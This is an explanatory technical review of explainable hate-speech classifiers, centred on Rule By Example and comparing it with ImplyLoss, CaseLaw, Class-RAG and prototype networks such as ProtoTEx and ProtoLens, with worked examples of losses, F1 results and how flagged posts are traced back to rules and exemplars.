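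ASTRA has the same strengths and gaps, as some of the weights reported by Karamanolakis and colleagues show. For "What is a baby turkey called?", the neural classifier wrongly proposed "description", but one rule proposed "entity" with a weight of 1 and the two other rules that fired got 0, so the rule accounts for the answer. For "What currency do they use in Brazil?", both rules that fired got a weight of 0 and the answer came from the neural classifier alone. A high weight also doesn't guarantee that a rule gives a good reason. On a question about the name of Lyndon Johnson's reform programme, a rule that wrongly proposed "human" got the full weight of 1, the same as a rule that correctly proposed "entity".

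Clarke and colleagues also argue that ImplyLoss needs rules for every class, which would rule it out for hate speech, where people write rules only for "flag". The training terms do not obviously require this. Hand-labelled harmless posts can teach the classifier which posts not to flag and show the rule network where a "flag" rule goes wrong. But if all the rules are for "flag", every accepted rule would vote for "flag", so the votes could only add flags. Awasthi and colleagues did not test a ruleset that covers only one class, so it is hard to know how well the method would work with one.

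Finally, they object that ImplyLoss narrows rules that are too broad but does not broaden rules that are too strict. This is true of the rule network, which applies only to texts on which a rule fires. The classifier network can still recognise "Females wreck every team they join" as hateful, but the prediction would not be attributed to any rule.

### How Rule By Example compares texts with exemplars

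Rule By Example tries to fix both faults by using similarity. It has two BERT-type encoders with 110 million parameters each. The text encoder takes the post as input, and the other encoder takes exemplars. Clarke and colleagues call the second one the rule encoder, although it never receives the rules themselves, which only determine which exemplars it receives.

For each training text, the procedure is as follows:

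1. Run all the rules on the text and collect the exemplars of those that fire.
2. Join these exemplars into one long text, with a separator between them. If no rule fires, use random exemplars from the whole ruleset instead.
3. Pass the text through the text encoder and the joined exemplars through the rule encoder. Each encoder produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment, and "mean pooling" averages these lists into a single embedding.
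4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and adjust both encoders to reduce the contrastive loss.

A contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of non-matching pairs apart. Here a pair matches if the text is hateful. The loss is

loss = ½ × [Y × D² + (1 − Y) × max(m − D, 0)²]

where Y is 1 for a hateful text and 0 for a harmless one, and D is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. The margin m is the distance beyond which a harmless text no longer adds to the loss. Clarke and colleagues give no value for it. They built on a software library whose documentation, Sentence Transformers' *Losses*, lists a default of 0.5, so the following example uses 0.5.

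The rule about "hate" or "loathe" plus "women" has the exemplar "I loathe women at work, nothing gets done". The hateful post "I hate working with women, they ruin every team" might start with a similarity of 0.6 to the exemplar, so its distance is 0.4 and its loss is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. Training pulls the two closer. The post "I hate how often women get interrupted in meetings" also matches the rule, and its wording might give it a similarity of 0.8. Because this post is harmless, its loss is ½ × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.045, and training pushes it away from the exemplar. Training stops pushing the harmless post away once its distance reaches 0.5, but it keeps pulling the hateful post closer until its distance is 0.

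The method narrows a broad rule because a text can satisfy the rule's conditions and still be far from the rule's exemplar. It also widens a strict rule, because a hateful post can be close to the exemplar without containing any of the rule's keywords.

The random exemplars are a weakness because they blur the differences between rules. The generic list misses most of the hateful texts in the Jigsaw and CAD test sets, so if the training texts are similar, most hateful texts in both collections are paired with random exemplars. A post attacking women may well be pulled towards an exemplar about immigrants. This teaches the encoders what hateful texts have in common, which helps detect them, but closeness to an exemplar may then show that a post is hateful without giving much indication of which rule it breaks.

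The predictions may also be partly random. If the system handles new texts the same way as training texts, as the description suggests, the score of a text that matches no rule depends partly on which exemplars the system happens to draw for it.

### How accurate is it?

Clarke and colleagues compared Rule By Example with two ordinary classifiers, one built on BERT and the other on MPNet. MPNet is an encoder whose pre-training makes its sentence embeddings better suited to comparison. They also trained these classifiers on the exemplars, so that every system saw the same number of texts. The F1 scores below are for the generic list of rules, with one exemplar per rule.

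| Texts | BERT | MPNet | Rule By Example, starting from BERT | Rule By Example, starting from MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
| Jigsaw | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.602 | 0.604 |
| CAD | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.445 | 0.476 |

The largest advantages over BERT, 4.1 points on Jigsaw and 4.3 on CAD, come partly from the better starting encoder. Compared with a baseline that uses the same encoder, the method adds 0.0, 3.9 and 1.2 points when it starts from BERT, and 1.4, 2.3 and 1.3 points when it starts from MPNet.

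Judging from the scores, the MPNet classifier catches about 480 of the 712 hateful comments on Jigsaw, with about 460 false alarms, while Rule By Example catches about 530, with about 515 false alarms. On CAD, Rule By Example catches about 22 more of the 428 hateful entries than MPNet does, with about 48 more false alarms. A platform could get a broadly similar tradeoff from an ordinary classifier by lowering the score at which it flags a post, although that might not raise F1.

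Clarke and colleagues say that they trained with several random seeds, but their main table gives a single figure per system without the spread, which matters when the gaps are this small. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.010 in F1 across five seeds for a BERT-based model on HateXplain. That F1 was averaged over three classes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an advantage of 0.013 on HateXplain could easily be chance. The CAD result also has sampling error, because recall measured on 428 entries is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way. The Jigsaw result is the most convincing, because the gain is larger and appears with both encoders.

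It is also unclear how much the rules contribute to the gains. On CAD, the highlight-based rules perform much worse on their own than the generic list, yet Rule By Example reaches 0.476 with either ruleset when it starts from MPNet. Clarke and colleagues take this kind of result as a sign that the method can make good use of poor rules. It is also possible that the contrastive training produces most of the gains and that almost any collection of hateful exemplars would work. Ignoring the rules and pairing every text with random exemplars would help to separate the two explanations, but Clarke and colleagues report no such experiment.

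There has been little follow-up that could settle this. Eilertsen and colleagues describe Rule By Example as related work but leave it out of their results table. Their own method trains the network to direct its attention to the words annotators highlighted in each text, rather than turning highlighted phrases into rules. The overlap between the model's highlights and the annotators' scored 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier method. Its F1 was 0.682, within the usual range for such models (plain BERT scored 0.674 and the best model 0.699).

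### Training without labels

Clarke and colleagues also tried to train without any labelled collection, using only the rules, their exemplars and a pile of unlabelled texts. Someone still has to write the rules and find at least one good exemplar for each, so "unsupervised", their word for this setting, is a little generous. They tested three strategies for getting better labels than the raw rules provide:

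- **Mean** averages the embeddings of a rule's exemplars, and labels a text hateful if its cosine similarity to this average reaches a threshold.
- **Concat** joins the exemplars into one text, encodes that, and then applies a threshold in the same way.
- **Distance** starts from the labels that the rules assign. For each rule, it measures how far apart the texts in the cover set are on average. If they are further apart than a threshold, it treats the rule as too broad and reverses the labels that the rule assigned.

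With a single exemplar per rule, Mean and Concat would be the same calculation. Both can label a text hateful even if no rule fires on it, so they extend the rules to more texts, whereas Distance only removes labels. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A rule for a specific slur, whose texts have an average distance of 0.3, keeps its labels. The rule that fires on "so" plus "gay" matches all kinds of posts, and if their average distance is 0.7, they all become "not hateful", including the hateful ones. Distance can also keep wrong labels. Complaints about how people treat women resemble one another, so a rule that wrongly matches only such complaints would have a low average distance.

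These are the F1 scores with the generic list:

| Texts | Rules alone | BERT on rule labels | MPNet on rule labels | Distance | Concat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.760 |
| Jigsaw | 0.226 | 0.310 | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.081 | 0.149 |
| CAD | 0.290 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.299 | 0.250 | 0.283 |

The paper's written summaries are inconsistent about where the method beats ordinary training on rule labels. One lists HateXplain and Jigsaw, and the other lists HateXplain and CAD. By these figures, the method beats both ordinary classifiers only on HateXplain, and even that lead is doubtful. Labeling everything hateful would score about 0.75 there, and Distance comes close to doing that, with a recall of 0.955 and a precision of 0.629. Its accuracy is 0.639, compared with 0.688 for BERT trained on the rules' labels.

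Distance is the most consistent of the three strategies. It beats the raw rules on all three collections, while Mean and Concat do very badly on Jigsaw. It helps more with the poor CAD rules, where it raises F1 from 0.194 to 0.252, while MPNet reaches only 0.196. First training the encoder on the unlabelled texts, to adapt it to their language, raises Distance's F1 to 0.317 on CAD but lowers it to 0.283 on Jigsaw.

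Labels make far more difference than the choice of strategy. On Jigsaw, the best score without labels is 0.331, while an ordinary BERT classifier trained on labelled comments scores 0.563.

### When rules are worth more than labels

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weaker Than You Think* that training on rules saves much less labelling than it seems to. Methods that learn from rule labels typically also use clean, hand-labelled validation texts to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues trained directly on those validation texts, without rules, and beat the rule-based methods in almost every case on eight datasets. Ten labelled texts per class were usually enough to beat them. One of the best rule-based methods did better only when there were fewer than about five per class. Without the validation texts, none of the rule-based methods did noticeably better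 than the rules' own labels.

They did not test ImplyLoss, but the criticism seems to apply. The question experiment used 68 labelled questions for training and another 500 for validation. A fair baseline would have trained on most of these 568 questions, and Awasthi and colleagues found that their method's advantage shrank as they added labelled questions.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that the usual test datasets are too easy. They measured how many clean labels a classifier needs to match one that also uses rules. Fewer than 200 were enough on four of six older datasets, but it took more than 1,000 to sort online banking queries into 77 intents, or Amazon reviews into 31 categories. In another dataset, the task is to find unfair clauses in terms of service, and more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class. There, a classifier trained on all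 the available clean labels was still about 5% behind one that also used rules.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels spread over 77 intents is only about 13 per intent, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues found. The number of labelled texts in each class seems to be what matters, and rules help when that number is hard to raise, either because there are many classes or because one of them is rare.

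If labelling a question takes ten seconds, the writer of the question rules could have labelled 540 questions in the 90 minutes spent on the rules, or about 90 for each of the six types. Labelling would probably have been a better use of the time for that task. Hate speech is different because it is rare. Fewer than 1% of the Jigsaw training comments are hateful, so 540 random comments would contain about five hateful ones. About one in six of the comments that the generic list flags is hateful, so 540 flagged comments would contain almost 90. Rules can therefore be useful for finding texts to label, even if nobody trains on the rules' own labels. The sample would also need some random comments, because the flagged ones will not include the kinds of abuse that the rules miss.

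Language models can now write examples, which again changes how much work training a classifier takes. *ARISE* (M, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate new texts for each class and a separate program to derive rules from the grammatical structure of labelled texts. The rules filter the generated texts, the remaining texts yield new rules, and the cycle repeats. Training on the results improved performance by about 7% on average across seven languages. In some tests, adding 20 generated texts per class worked better than adding contrastive training. But a rule such as "a certain verb with any noun as its subject" is harder to show to a post's author than a keyword is, and ARISE is designed for accuracy rather than for explaining decisions.

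Rule By Example takes more computation than any keyword filter. All the experiments together, including the BERT baseline, took about 2,000 hours of GPU time, though a single training run would need only a small part of that. Clarke and colleagues concede that for some applications the gain in quality may not justify the computation needed to run the model. They point out that a platform can save time by encoding its exemplars in advance. This works well for single exemplars, but when several rules fire at once, the joined text is usually new, and the encoder has to process it from scratch.

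They also say that users can add a rule and an exemplar for a new kind of abuse without retraining. That would be valuable because slang changes quickly, but they report no results that test this. An encoder whose training data didn't include a new slur might not place posts containing it near the exemplar.

Rule By Example uses three collections, each with over a thousand hateful texts for training. With that many labels, an ordinary classifier built on a good encoder comes within one to three points of Rule By Example. A platform that only wants better detection would probably do better to spend the money on more labels. Rule By Example's extra training makes more sense for a platform that wants the exemplars to influence the classifier's decisions and is willing to check whether they do.

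## Tracing a flagged text back to rules and exemplars

Rule By Example looks for a reason only after its encoders have marked a text as positive. Clarke and colleagues describe the search very briefly. It amounts to four steps:

1. Run every rule on the flagged text and list the ones that fire.
2. Compare the text's embedding with the stored embedding of each exemplar, and find the nearest exemplars.
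3. Look up the rules to which those exemplars belong.
4. Show the rules and the exemplars to the reader.

Running the rules is ordinary pattern matching, so anyone who repeats it will get the same list of matches. For the neighbour search, however, Clarke and colleagues specify neither how many exemplars to retrieve nor how similar they must be. Every text has a nearest exemplar, however dissimilar, so a system without a similarity cut-off will always return one.

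A good cut-off is hard to guess because these similarities have no fixed meaning. The text encoder and the rule encoder have separate weights, so a post identical to an exemplar might still score well below 1. Training also pulls hateful texts that match no rule towards random exemplars, which may leave a flagged post almost equally close to dozens of them. A similarity of 0.91 to the nearest exemplar means very little if the fortieth has 0.89.

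In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) set similarity cut-offs using labelled posts. Their system, CaseLaw, classifies posts from the social platform RedNote by a vote among similar posts that moderators have already labelled. They give each stored post its own minimum similarity, based on how many violations that minimum would help catch in a validation set and how many safe posts it would wrongly flag. Posts with only implicit hostility get a higher minimum. The same approach would work for exemplars. If 19 of the 20 labelled posts with a similarity above 0.7 to an exemplar are hateful, but only 11 of the 20 between 0.6 and 0.7 are, then 0.7 is the safer cut-off for that exemplar.

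CaseLaw retrieves 16 posts for each vote, and retrieving more helped little. A person reading an explanation will probably want to see only one or two.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a forum has two rules with one exemplar each. The women rule flags posts that contain "women" and either "hate" or "loathe", and its exemplar is "I loathe women at work, nothing gets done". The immigrant rule flags posts that contain both "immigrants" and "ruin", and its exemplar is "Immigrants ruin every town they move to". The forum shows an exemplar as support only if its similarity to the flagged post is at least 0.6. The similarities below are invented.

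| Flagged post | Fired rule | Similarity to women exemplar | Similarity to immigrant exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate working with women, they ruin every team" | women | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| "I hate seeing immigrants talk to our women" | women | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| "Females wreck every team they join" | none | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| "Nobody over 70 should get a vote" | none | 0.55 | 0.31 |

For the post about working with women, the fired rule and the nearest exemplar agree. The forum could show the author the rule, with "hate" and "women" highlighted in the post, next to the exemplar and the relevant clause of the forum's terms. If the rule has had high precision on recent posts, the forum could reasonably send this notice before a moderator reads the post, at least for mild measures. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule and the encoders both respond to the same words.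 "I hate how often women get interrupted in meetings" also fires the rule and shares much of the exemplar's wording. If the encoders have not learned to distinguish such complaints from contempt for women, the trace for this harmless post will look just as convincing.

The post about immigrants triggers the rule about women, but its nearest exemplar belongs to the rule about immigrants. The flag is probably right, but the rule that fired is a poor reason for it. A moderator should see both rules and both similarities, and decide which rule applies, if either does, before sending the author a reason. The rule writer should also see the case, because the rule about immigrants did not fire on a post it should cover.

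The post "Females wreck every team they join" matches no rule but is close to the women exemplar. The forum can show its author the exemplar and state plainly that no rule matched. Citing the exemplar's rule, which is about "hate" and "women", is risky here because the author can see that the post contains neither word. A person should confirm that the comparison is fair before the forum removes the post.

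The post about voters over 70 fires no rule, and its highest similarity, 0.55, is below the cut-off. The display should show that the system found no rule or exemplar that explains the flag. The post should go to a moderator without an exemplar attached, since a poor match might prompt the moderator to look for a resemblance that isn't there. The flag may be a false alarm, or the post may be a kind of abuse that the rules do not cover, in which case it could become the exemplar for a new rule. CaseLaw likewise sends a post to human review if no stored post reaches its minimum similarity.

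Classifiers often flag text on which no rule fires. On Jigsaw, the generic list fires on about 257 of the 712 hateful comments, while Rule By Example, starting from MPNet, flags about 531 of them. So at least 274 of its correct flags, or 52%, have no fired rule. The same calculation gives at least 59% for CAD and 23% for HateXplain. A ruleset that fires more often, such as the highlight-based CAD rules, would leave fewer flags without a fired rule, but the rules that fire would not necessarily give good reasons for the flags.

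### Which parts of the trace affected the flag

Suppose the forum flags every post whose similarity score is at least 0.5. Only the women rule fires on "I hate working with women, they ruin every team", so the rule encoder receives only that rule's exemplar, and the score is the 0.81 in the table. The fired rule affects the score only by determining which exemplar the system compares with the post. If the similarity had been 0.4, the forum would not have flagged the post, even though the rule fired.

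The score for the post about immigrants is 0.55, its similarity to the exemplar of the rule about women. The 0.78 comes from the neighbour search, which runs after the decision, so the forum would have flagged the post without it. The rule about immigrants seems to fit the post better, but it had no part in the score. Its exemplar helped to shape the encoders during training, but so did thousands of other texts.

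If several rules fire, the trace can list them all but cannot divide the score among them, because the system computes a single similarity for their joined exemplars. Recomputing the score without one rule's exemplar would roughly estimate that rule's contribution. Some fired rules may contribute nothing, because a standard BERT encoder can process only 512 words or word fragments at once, and the software usually cuts off the end of longer text. The trace could then list a rule whose exemplar never reached the encoder.

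The problem is worse when no rule fires and the score seems to rest on randomly drawn exemplars. Suppose the system draws one exemplar for "Females wreck every team they join". With the exemplar about women, the post scores 0.78 and the forum flags it, but with the one about immigrants, it scores 0.31 and stays up. The post about voters over 70 would score either 0.55 or 0.31, also depending on the draw.

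In the real ruleset for HateXplain, the generic list has 377 exemplars, so a random draw of five would include the nearest one only about 1.3% of the time. The trace would nearly always show a comparison that the system did not use for the score.

A developer could save the drawn exemplars and show those instead. The explanation would be faithful to the decision but could seem absurd, since a person might learn that the forum removed a post about women because it resembled a post about immigrants. Averaging the score over many draws would make the decision more stable but would not explain it. The best option is probably to score the text against its nearest exemplars whenever no rule fires, so that the trace and the decision use the same comparison. But the encoders were not trained on such pairs, so the developer would have to measure the accuracy again.

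### The published traces

Clarke and colleagues show three traces, one from each collection. Each consists of a flagged text, one fired rule and one exemplar, without a similarity value. All three exemplars contain the keywords of the fired rule, so none shows a disagreement or a flag without a fired rule. It is also unclear from the table whether the neighbour search found these exemplars or they are the ones stored with the fired rules.

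The HateXplain trace is the best of them. Its flag would be defensible and its explanation partly useful. The flagged text attributes "severe mental illness" to "these queers", and the rule fires on the word "queers". The rule would be a bad reason by itself, because many people use the word for themselves. The exemplar calls the same group self-righteous and links gay men to paedophilia. The accusations differ but express similar contempt, so a moderator who saw the rule and exemplar together would understand the objection.

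The Jigsaw trace uses the rule about "so" and "gay". The flagged text is the complaint about gay people on a show, and it includes the question "since when it was okay to be gay". The flag is right, but the trace gives the wrong reason, because the "so" in this text is part of "so many". The rule probably came from "so gay" used as an insult, roughly as it is used against another Wikipedia editor in the exemplar. A rule that required the two words side by side would not have matched the flagged text. An author who received this explanation might well conclude that the site bans the word "gay".

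The CAD trace, which pairs "What a little b****" with a remark about tuna, does not justify the flag. Clarke and colleagues count only abuse directed at an identity as hateful in this collection, and CAD has a separate category for abuse directed at a person. The flagged text looks like an insult to one person, so the flag may be a false alarm by that standard, but the trace does not include the correct label. The exemplar must have been labeled hateful, or the selection procedure would not have accepted it. The rest of the conversation may have made the meaning clear to the annotators, but the trace does not include it.

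So one of the three traces supports its flag reasonably well. Three examples are far too few to estimate how often the method gives good reasons, and Clarke and colleagues don't say how they chose them. They describe the displayed rules and exemplars as "responsible" for the predictions, and suggest that the traces could guide users and increase their trust. But they measure only precision, recall, F1 and accuracy, which depend on the flags alone, so a system could score just as well if the exemplars it displayed were chosen at random.

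### Posts that stay up

Someone who reports a post that then stays up may also want a reason. Rule By Example can explain little here, because it traces only positive predictions and all its rules and exemplars concern hateful texts. Training pushes harmless texts away from the exemplars without pulling them towards anything, so a trace could show at most that no rule fired and no exemplar was close. It would show the same for a recipe as for a hateful post in slang that the encoders do not recognise.

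The system can partly explain why it didn't flag a post if a rule fired but the score was too low. For the complaint about women getting interrupted, it could report that the women rule fired but that the post had a similarity of only 0.3 to the rule's exemplar. Both facts are part of the computation and show why the post stayed up, though not what makes it acceptable. Such explanations would cover few posts, because the generic list fires on only about 2% of the Jigsaw test comments and 3% of the CAD test entries.

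Storing harmless examples as well would give a more useful reason. In CaseLaw, posts that moderators judged safe count as votes alongside the violations, so a post that stays up can have precedents too. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also uses both kinds. It finds the two nearest safe and the two nearest unsafe examples for each text and gives all four to a language model, which makes the decision.

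A forum that uses Rule By Example could keep one well-chosen false alarm with each rule, labelled "allowed". For the rule about women, this could be the complaint about interruptions. If someone reported a similar post, the forum could show them the rule's original example and the allowed one, and say which the post resembles more. The allowed example would help readers understand the policy, but it wouldn't explain the network's decision, because it would have no effect on the score unless developers also changed the training.

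### Editing the rules after training

Clarke and colleagues claim that users can add rules, modify broad ones, and give existing rules more exemplars, all without retraining. This claim is untested, but the procedure makes it possible to work out what such edits would do.

Suppose members of the forum start calling immigrants "boaters". The post "Boaters everywhere again, get them out" fires no rule, so the system compares it with random exemplars and perhaps scores it 0.4. The rule writer then adds a rule that fires on "boaters", with the exemplar "Boaters are wrecking this town". The system now compares the post with that exemplar and might score it 0.7, high enough for the forum to flag it. The new rule takes effect as soon as someone encodes its exemplar.

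But "Boaters enjoyed a sunny regatta" also fires the new rule. Training pushed harmless posts like this away from the exemplars for the original rules, but the encoders haven't been trained on the new rule and may not distinguish the two meanings of "boaters" well. Until someone retrains them, a new rule may behave more like a plain keyword filter than the older rules do.

Deleting a rule does not always stop the system from flagging the posts that the rule covered. Suppose the women rule keeps flagging harmless complaints and the rule writer deletes it. Unless another rule fires on these posts, the system then compares them with random exemplars and may flag some of them again, this time without a rule to explain the decision. The rule writer cannot correct this by adding a harmless counterexample, because the method has no way to use one. Narrowing the rule has the same effect on every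 post that it no longer covers.

Two other systems provide some evidence that editing examples can work, though neither result applies directly to Rule By Example. Chen and colleagues trained their language model on one set of prompts and tested it on another, where it did badly. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Adding 1,691 examples to the library raised this from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining. In a broader test that included deliberately garbled prompts, the average rose from 0.235 to 0.677, and adding only 212 examples raised it to 0.501. However, the new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so they were probably a closer match than a moderator's first few examples of a new kind of abuse would be.

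Moderators who edit the library may find it much harder to make a system stop flagging something than to make it start. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations stored with the examples. The system changed its prediction for 99.49% of safe prompts but only 12.29% of unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the underlying language model's earlier safety training.

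CaseLaw avoids this problem because the stored labels determine the outcome. Lu and colleagues tested a policy change that exempted content such as factual posts about one individual and constructive posts about relations between men and women. The change relabeled 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. After they updated the stored cases, average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% and average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. In the same test, Class-RAG's average precision fell from 79.5% to 66.0% and its average recall from 78.6% to 66.1%. Updating CaseLaw was still a lot of work, since about 8,000 of the 40,000 posts in its library needed new labels if the changes were evenly spread.

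To find the cases that a policy change might affect, Lu and colleagues search for stored posts similar to a few representative examples and run keyword searches for the people or groups that the new policy concerns. Their experiments also suggest adding examples sparingly. When near-duplicates made up 75% of the library, the F1 score averaged over the labels fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. Rule By Example doesn't use a vote that duplicates could dominate, but they could skew its random draws of exemplars. If someone added 100 exemplars about "boaters" to the 377 on HateXplain, about a fifth of all draws would come from that one rule.

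A rule writer can check an edit to Rule By Example by scoring the same posts before and after it:

1. Collect labelled posts and a few thousand recent unlabelled ones. Include harmless posts that contain the new keyword.
2. Fix the random draws for posts that match no rule, because otherwise some scores will change by chance.
3. Make the edit, score the posts again and list every post whose prediction changed.
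4. Read the changed posts and count how many of the changes are correct.
5. Compare the traces as well as the predictions.

If the draws stay fixed, adding a rule should change only the scores of posts on which it fires, and deleting a rule should change only the scores of posts on which it used to fire. Any other change suggests a software bug.

Comparing traces can reveal a side effect that does not show in the predictions. The new exemplar may become the nearest neighbour of older flagged posts, including posts that do not contain "boaters". Their scores stay the same, but the forum would now give their authors a different reason for the same decision. To avoid this, the forum should save the trace it showed when it flagged each post, along with the ruleset version, so that a moderator handling an appeal sees the same reason the author saw.

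## Building classifiers that decide by comparison with examples

The exemplars in a Rule By Example trace may not have contributed to the score. A classifier can avoid this by computing its score only from comparisons with examples. Prototype networks compare each text with a limited number of learned points, and nearest-neighbour classifiers compare it with labelled texts.

### How a prototype network decides

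A prototype is a list of numbers as long as an embedding. Training places it among the embeddings of a group of similar texts. Suppose a forum trains a network with one prototype near posts that show contempt for women, one near posts hostile to immigrants, and one near ordinary posts. The network handles "I hate working with women, they ruin every team" as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. The encoder turns the post into an embedding.
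2. The network measures the distance from this embedding to each prototype, and gets 0.5 for women, 2 for immigrants and 1 for ordinary posts.
3. It converts the distances into similarities. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, divide 1 by the distance, which here gives 2, 0.5 and 1.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight for the class "flag". With weights of 1, 1 and −1, the contributions are 2, 0.5 and −1, and the class score is 1.5. With the opposite weights, the score for "do not flag" is −1.5.
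5. Softmax turns the two scores into a probability of 0.95 for "flag".
6. The system shows the training texts nearest to the prototypes that contributed most, in this case posts about women.

Anyone can check how much a prototype mattered by leaving it out. Without the women prototype, the score for "flag" falls to −0.5 and the score for "do not flag" rises to 0.5, so the forum would not have flagged the post.

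Training has to place the prototypes as well as choose the weights. The usual classification loss rewards correct predictions, but it doesn't stop the network from putting a prototype in an empty region where no text could illustrate it. Most designs therefore add two terms:

L₁ = average over prototypes of (squared distance to the nearest training text)

L₂ = average over training texts of (squared distance to the nearest prototype)

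Training needs both L₁, which keeps each prototype close to some text, and L₂, which keeps each text close to some prototype. Suppose three texts lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line and the two prototypes lie at 0 and 1. L₁ is zero because each prototype coincides with a text, but the text at 5 is far from both prototypes, so any example the system showed for it would be a poor match. L₂ is (0 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 5.3, and training would reduce it by moving a prototype towards that text.

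These terms still allow several prototypes to end up in the same place or among texts of the wrong class. Xie and colleagues assign each prototype to a class and add terms that pull texts towards the prototypes of their own class and push them away from those of other classes.

### ProtoTEx and the class with nothing in common

In *PROTOTEX* (2022), Das, Gupta and colleagues adapted this design from image recognition to text. They used it to classify whether sentences from news articles contain propaganda. About 35% of the 21,230 sentences in the dataset do, and the dataset distinguishes 18 propaganda techniques, such as name-calling and exaggeration.

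ProtoTEx has 19 prototypes for propaganda and a single "negative prototype" for everything else. Sentences that use the same propaganda technique resemble each other, but sentences without propaganda may have nothing else in common, just as harmless forum posts range from recipes to bicycle repair. Without the negative prototype, the network could recognise a harmless sentence only by its distance from all the propaganda prototypes.

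Training alternates between two kinds of pass. One moves the prototypes towards the training sentences. The other adjusts the encoder and the class weights to improve the predictions and draw each sentence towards its nearest prototype. Each pass handles one class at a time, so that ordinary sentences gather around the negative prototype.

Das and colleagues built ProtoTEx on BART-large, a pretrained encoder, and compared it with ordinary classifiers:

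| System | F1 for propaganda | Average F1 of both classes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours, using BART-large | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Simple version, no negative prototype | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx, distances not rescaled | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The classifier that decides by comparison performed almost as well as the same encoder with an ordinary output layer. Das and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over the simple version to the negative prototype. However, the simple version also lacks the alternating passes, which may account for part of the difference.

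Rescaling each sentence's distances before weighting them raised the average F1 from 0.69 to 0.75, and it mattered even more for the explanations. When Das and colleagues collected the five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes, rescaling increased the number of different sentences from 17 to 88, out of a possible 100. With only 17, the system would have justified very different flags with the same few examples.

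The negative prototype is more useful for accuracy than for explanation. The training sentences near it are ordinary and have no particular connection to the new text. If a forum used such a network, someone who asked why a reported post stayed up would probably see an unrelated harmless post.

### The gap between a prototype and its text

Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx's explanations faithful by design because the prototypes feed directly into the class scores. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) reject this claim for both ProtoTEx and Proto-lm. Three of these four researchers had built Proto-lm.

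One objection is that both systems show the prototypes nearest to the text, although the class score also depends on the prototypes' weights. If the immigrant prototype in the forum example had a weight of 5 instead of 1, it would contribute 2.5 to the flag, more than the 2 from the women prototype, despite being four times as far away. The system would still display posts about women. Koulogeorge and colleagues would instead rank prototypes by their contribution (similarity times weight) and allow only positive weights, so that no prototype can count against a class.

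Ranking by contribution is clearly right and needs no retraining. The restriction to positive weights is more doubtful for ProtoTEx, which Koulogeorge and colleagues describe as weighting raw distances instead of similarities. If that is accurate, a prototype with a positive weight contributes more when the text resembles it less, so the top-ranked example could look nothing like the flagged text.

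The other objection is that readers never see the prototype. A prototype is a vector that need not match any text, so the system displays the nearest training text, which plays no part in the calculation. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its displayed text on film reviews and on research papers about cancer, and found that it was above zero for every prototype in both systems.

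That result is unsurprising, since training can put a prototype anywhere, and a small gap does little harm. By the triangle inequality, the flagged post's distance to the displayed text differs from its distance to the prototype by at most the gap. If the post is 0.5 from the prototype and the gap is 0.05, the displayed text is between 0.45 and 0.55 from the post. With a gap of 0.6, it could be as far as 1.1 away and might resemble the post less than many other texts do. A developer could therefore report the gap next to each example, or check whether the prediction changes when the displayed text's embedding replaces the prototype.

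Koulogeorge and colleagues remove the gap by making that replacement permanent after training. This change and the positive weights together raised Proto-lm's accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across several encoders and tasks, but lowered ProtoTEx's by 2.9. They call the losses minor, which is true of some tasks but not others. With BART-large, ProtoTEx lost 1.3 points on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but 14.5 points (from 77.6 to 63.1) on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These figures combine both changes, so they don't show which one caused the losses.

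Even after the replacement, the system cannot report why the encoder placed a post close to a particular training text.

### Matching parts of a text

A long text is hard to compare as a whole. A film review may praise the acting and complain about the plot, and a forum post may contain one hateful sentence among ten harmless ones. ProtoLens, which Wei and Zhu (2025) present in *ProtoLens*, finds a separate passage of the text for each prototype:

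1. It cuts the text into short runs of words (runs of five worked best), and computes the cosine similarity between each run and each prototype.
2. For each prototype, a small network models where in the text the similarities are high as a mixture of bell curves. The curve with the greatest weight sets the centre and length of the passage.
3. The encoder processes the chosen passage by itself, and the system computes the passage's similarity to the prototype.
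4. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

ProtoLens also keeps its prototypes close to real sentences during training. It clusters the training sentences, takes the 50 nearest to each cluster's centre as candidates, and repeatedly moves each prototype towards the average of its three closest candidates. This should reduce the gap between a prototype and its text but does not eliminate it, because the average of three sentences is not a sentence. An additional loss term spreads the prototypes apart.

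ProtoLens shows readers which passages affected a prediction, which prototypes they resembled and how much each contributed. In one positive film review, it matched "some great actors playing these characters" to a prototype about good acting. Multiplying the similarity (0.730) by the prototype's weight (0.931) gives a contribution of about 0.68. A passage describing the film as a funny crime comedy contributed only about 0.14, mostly because its prototype had a low weight.

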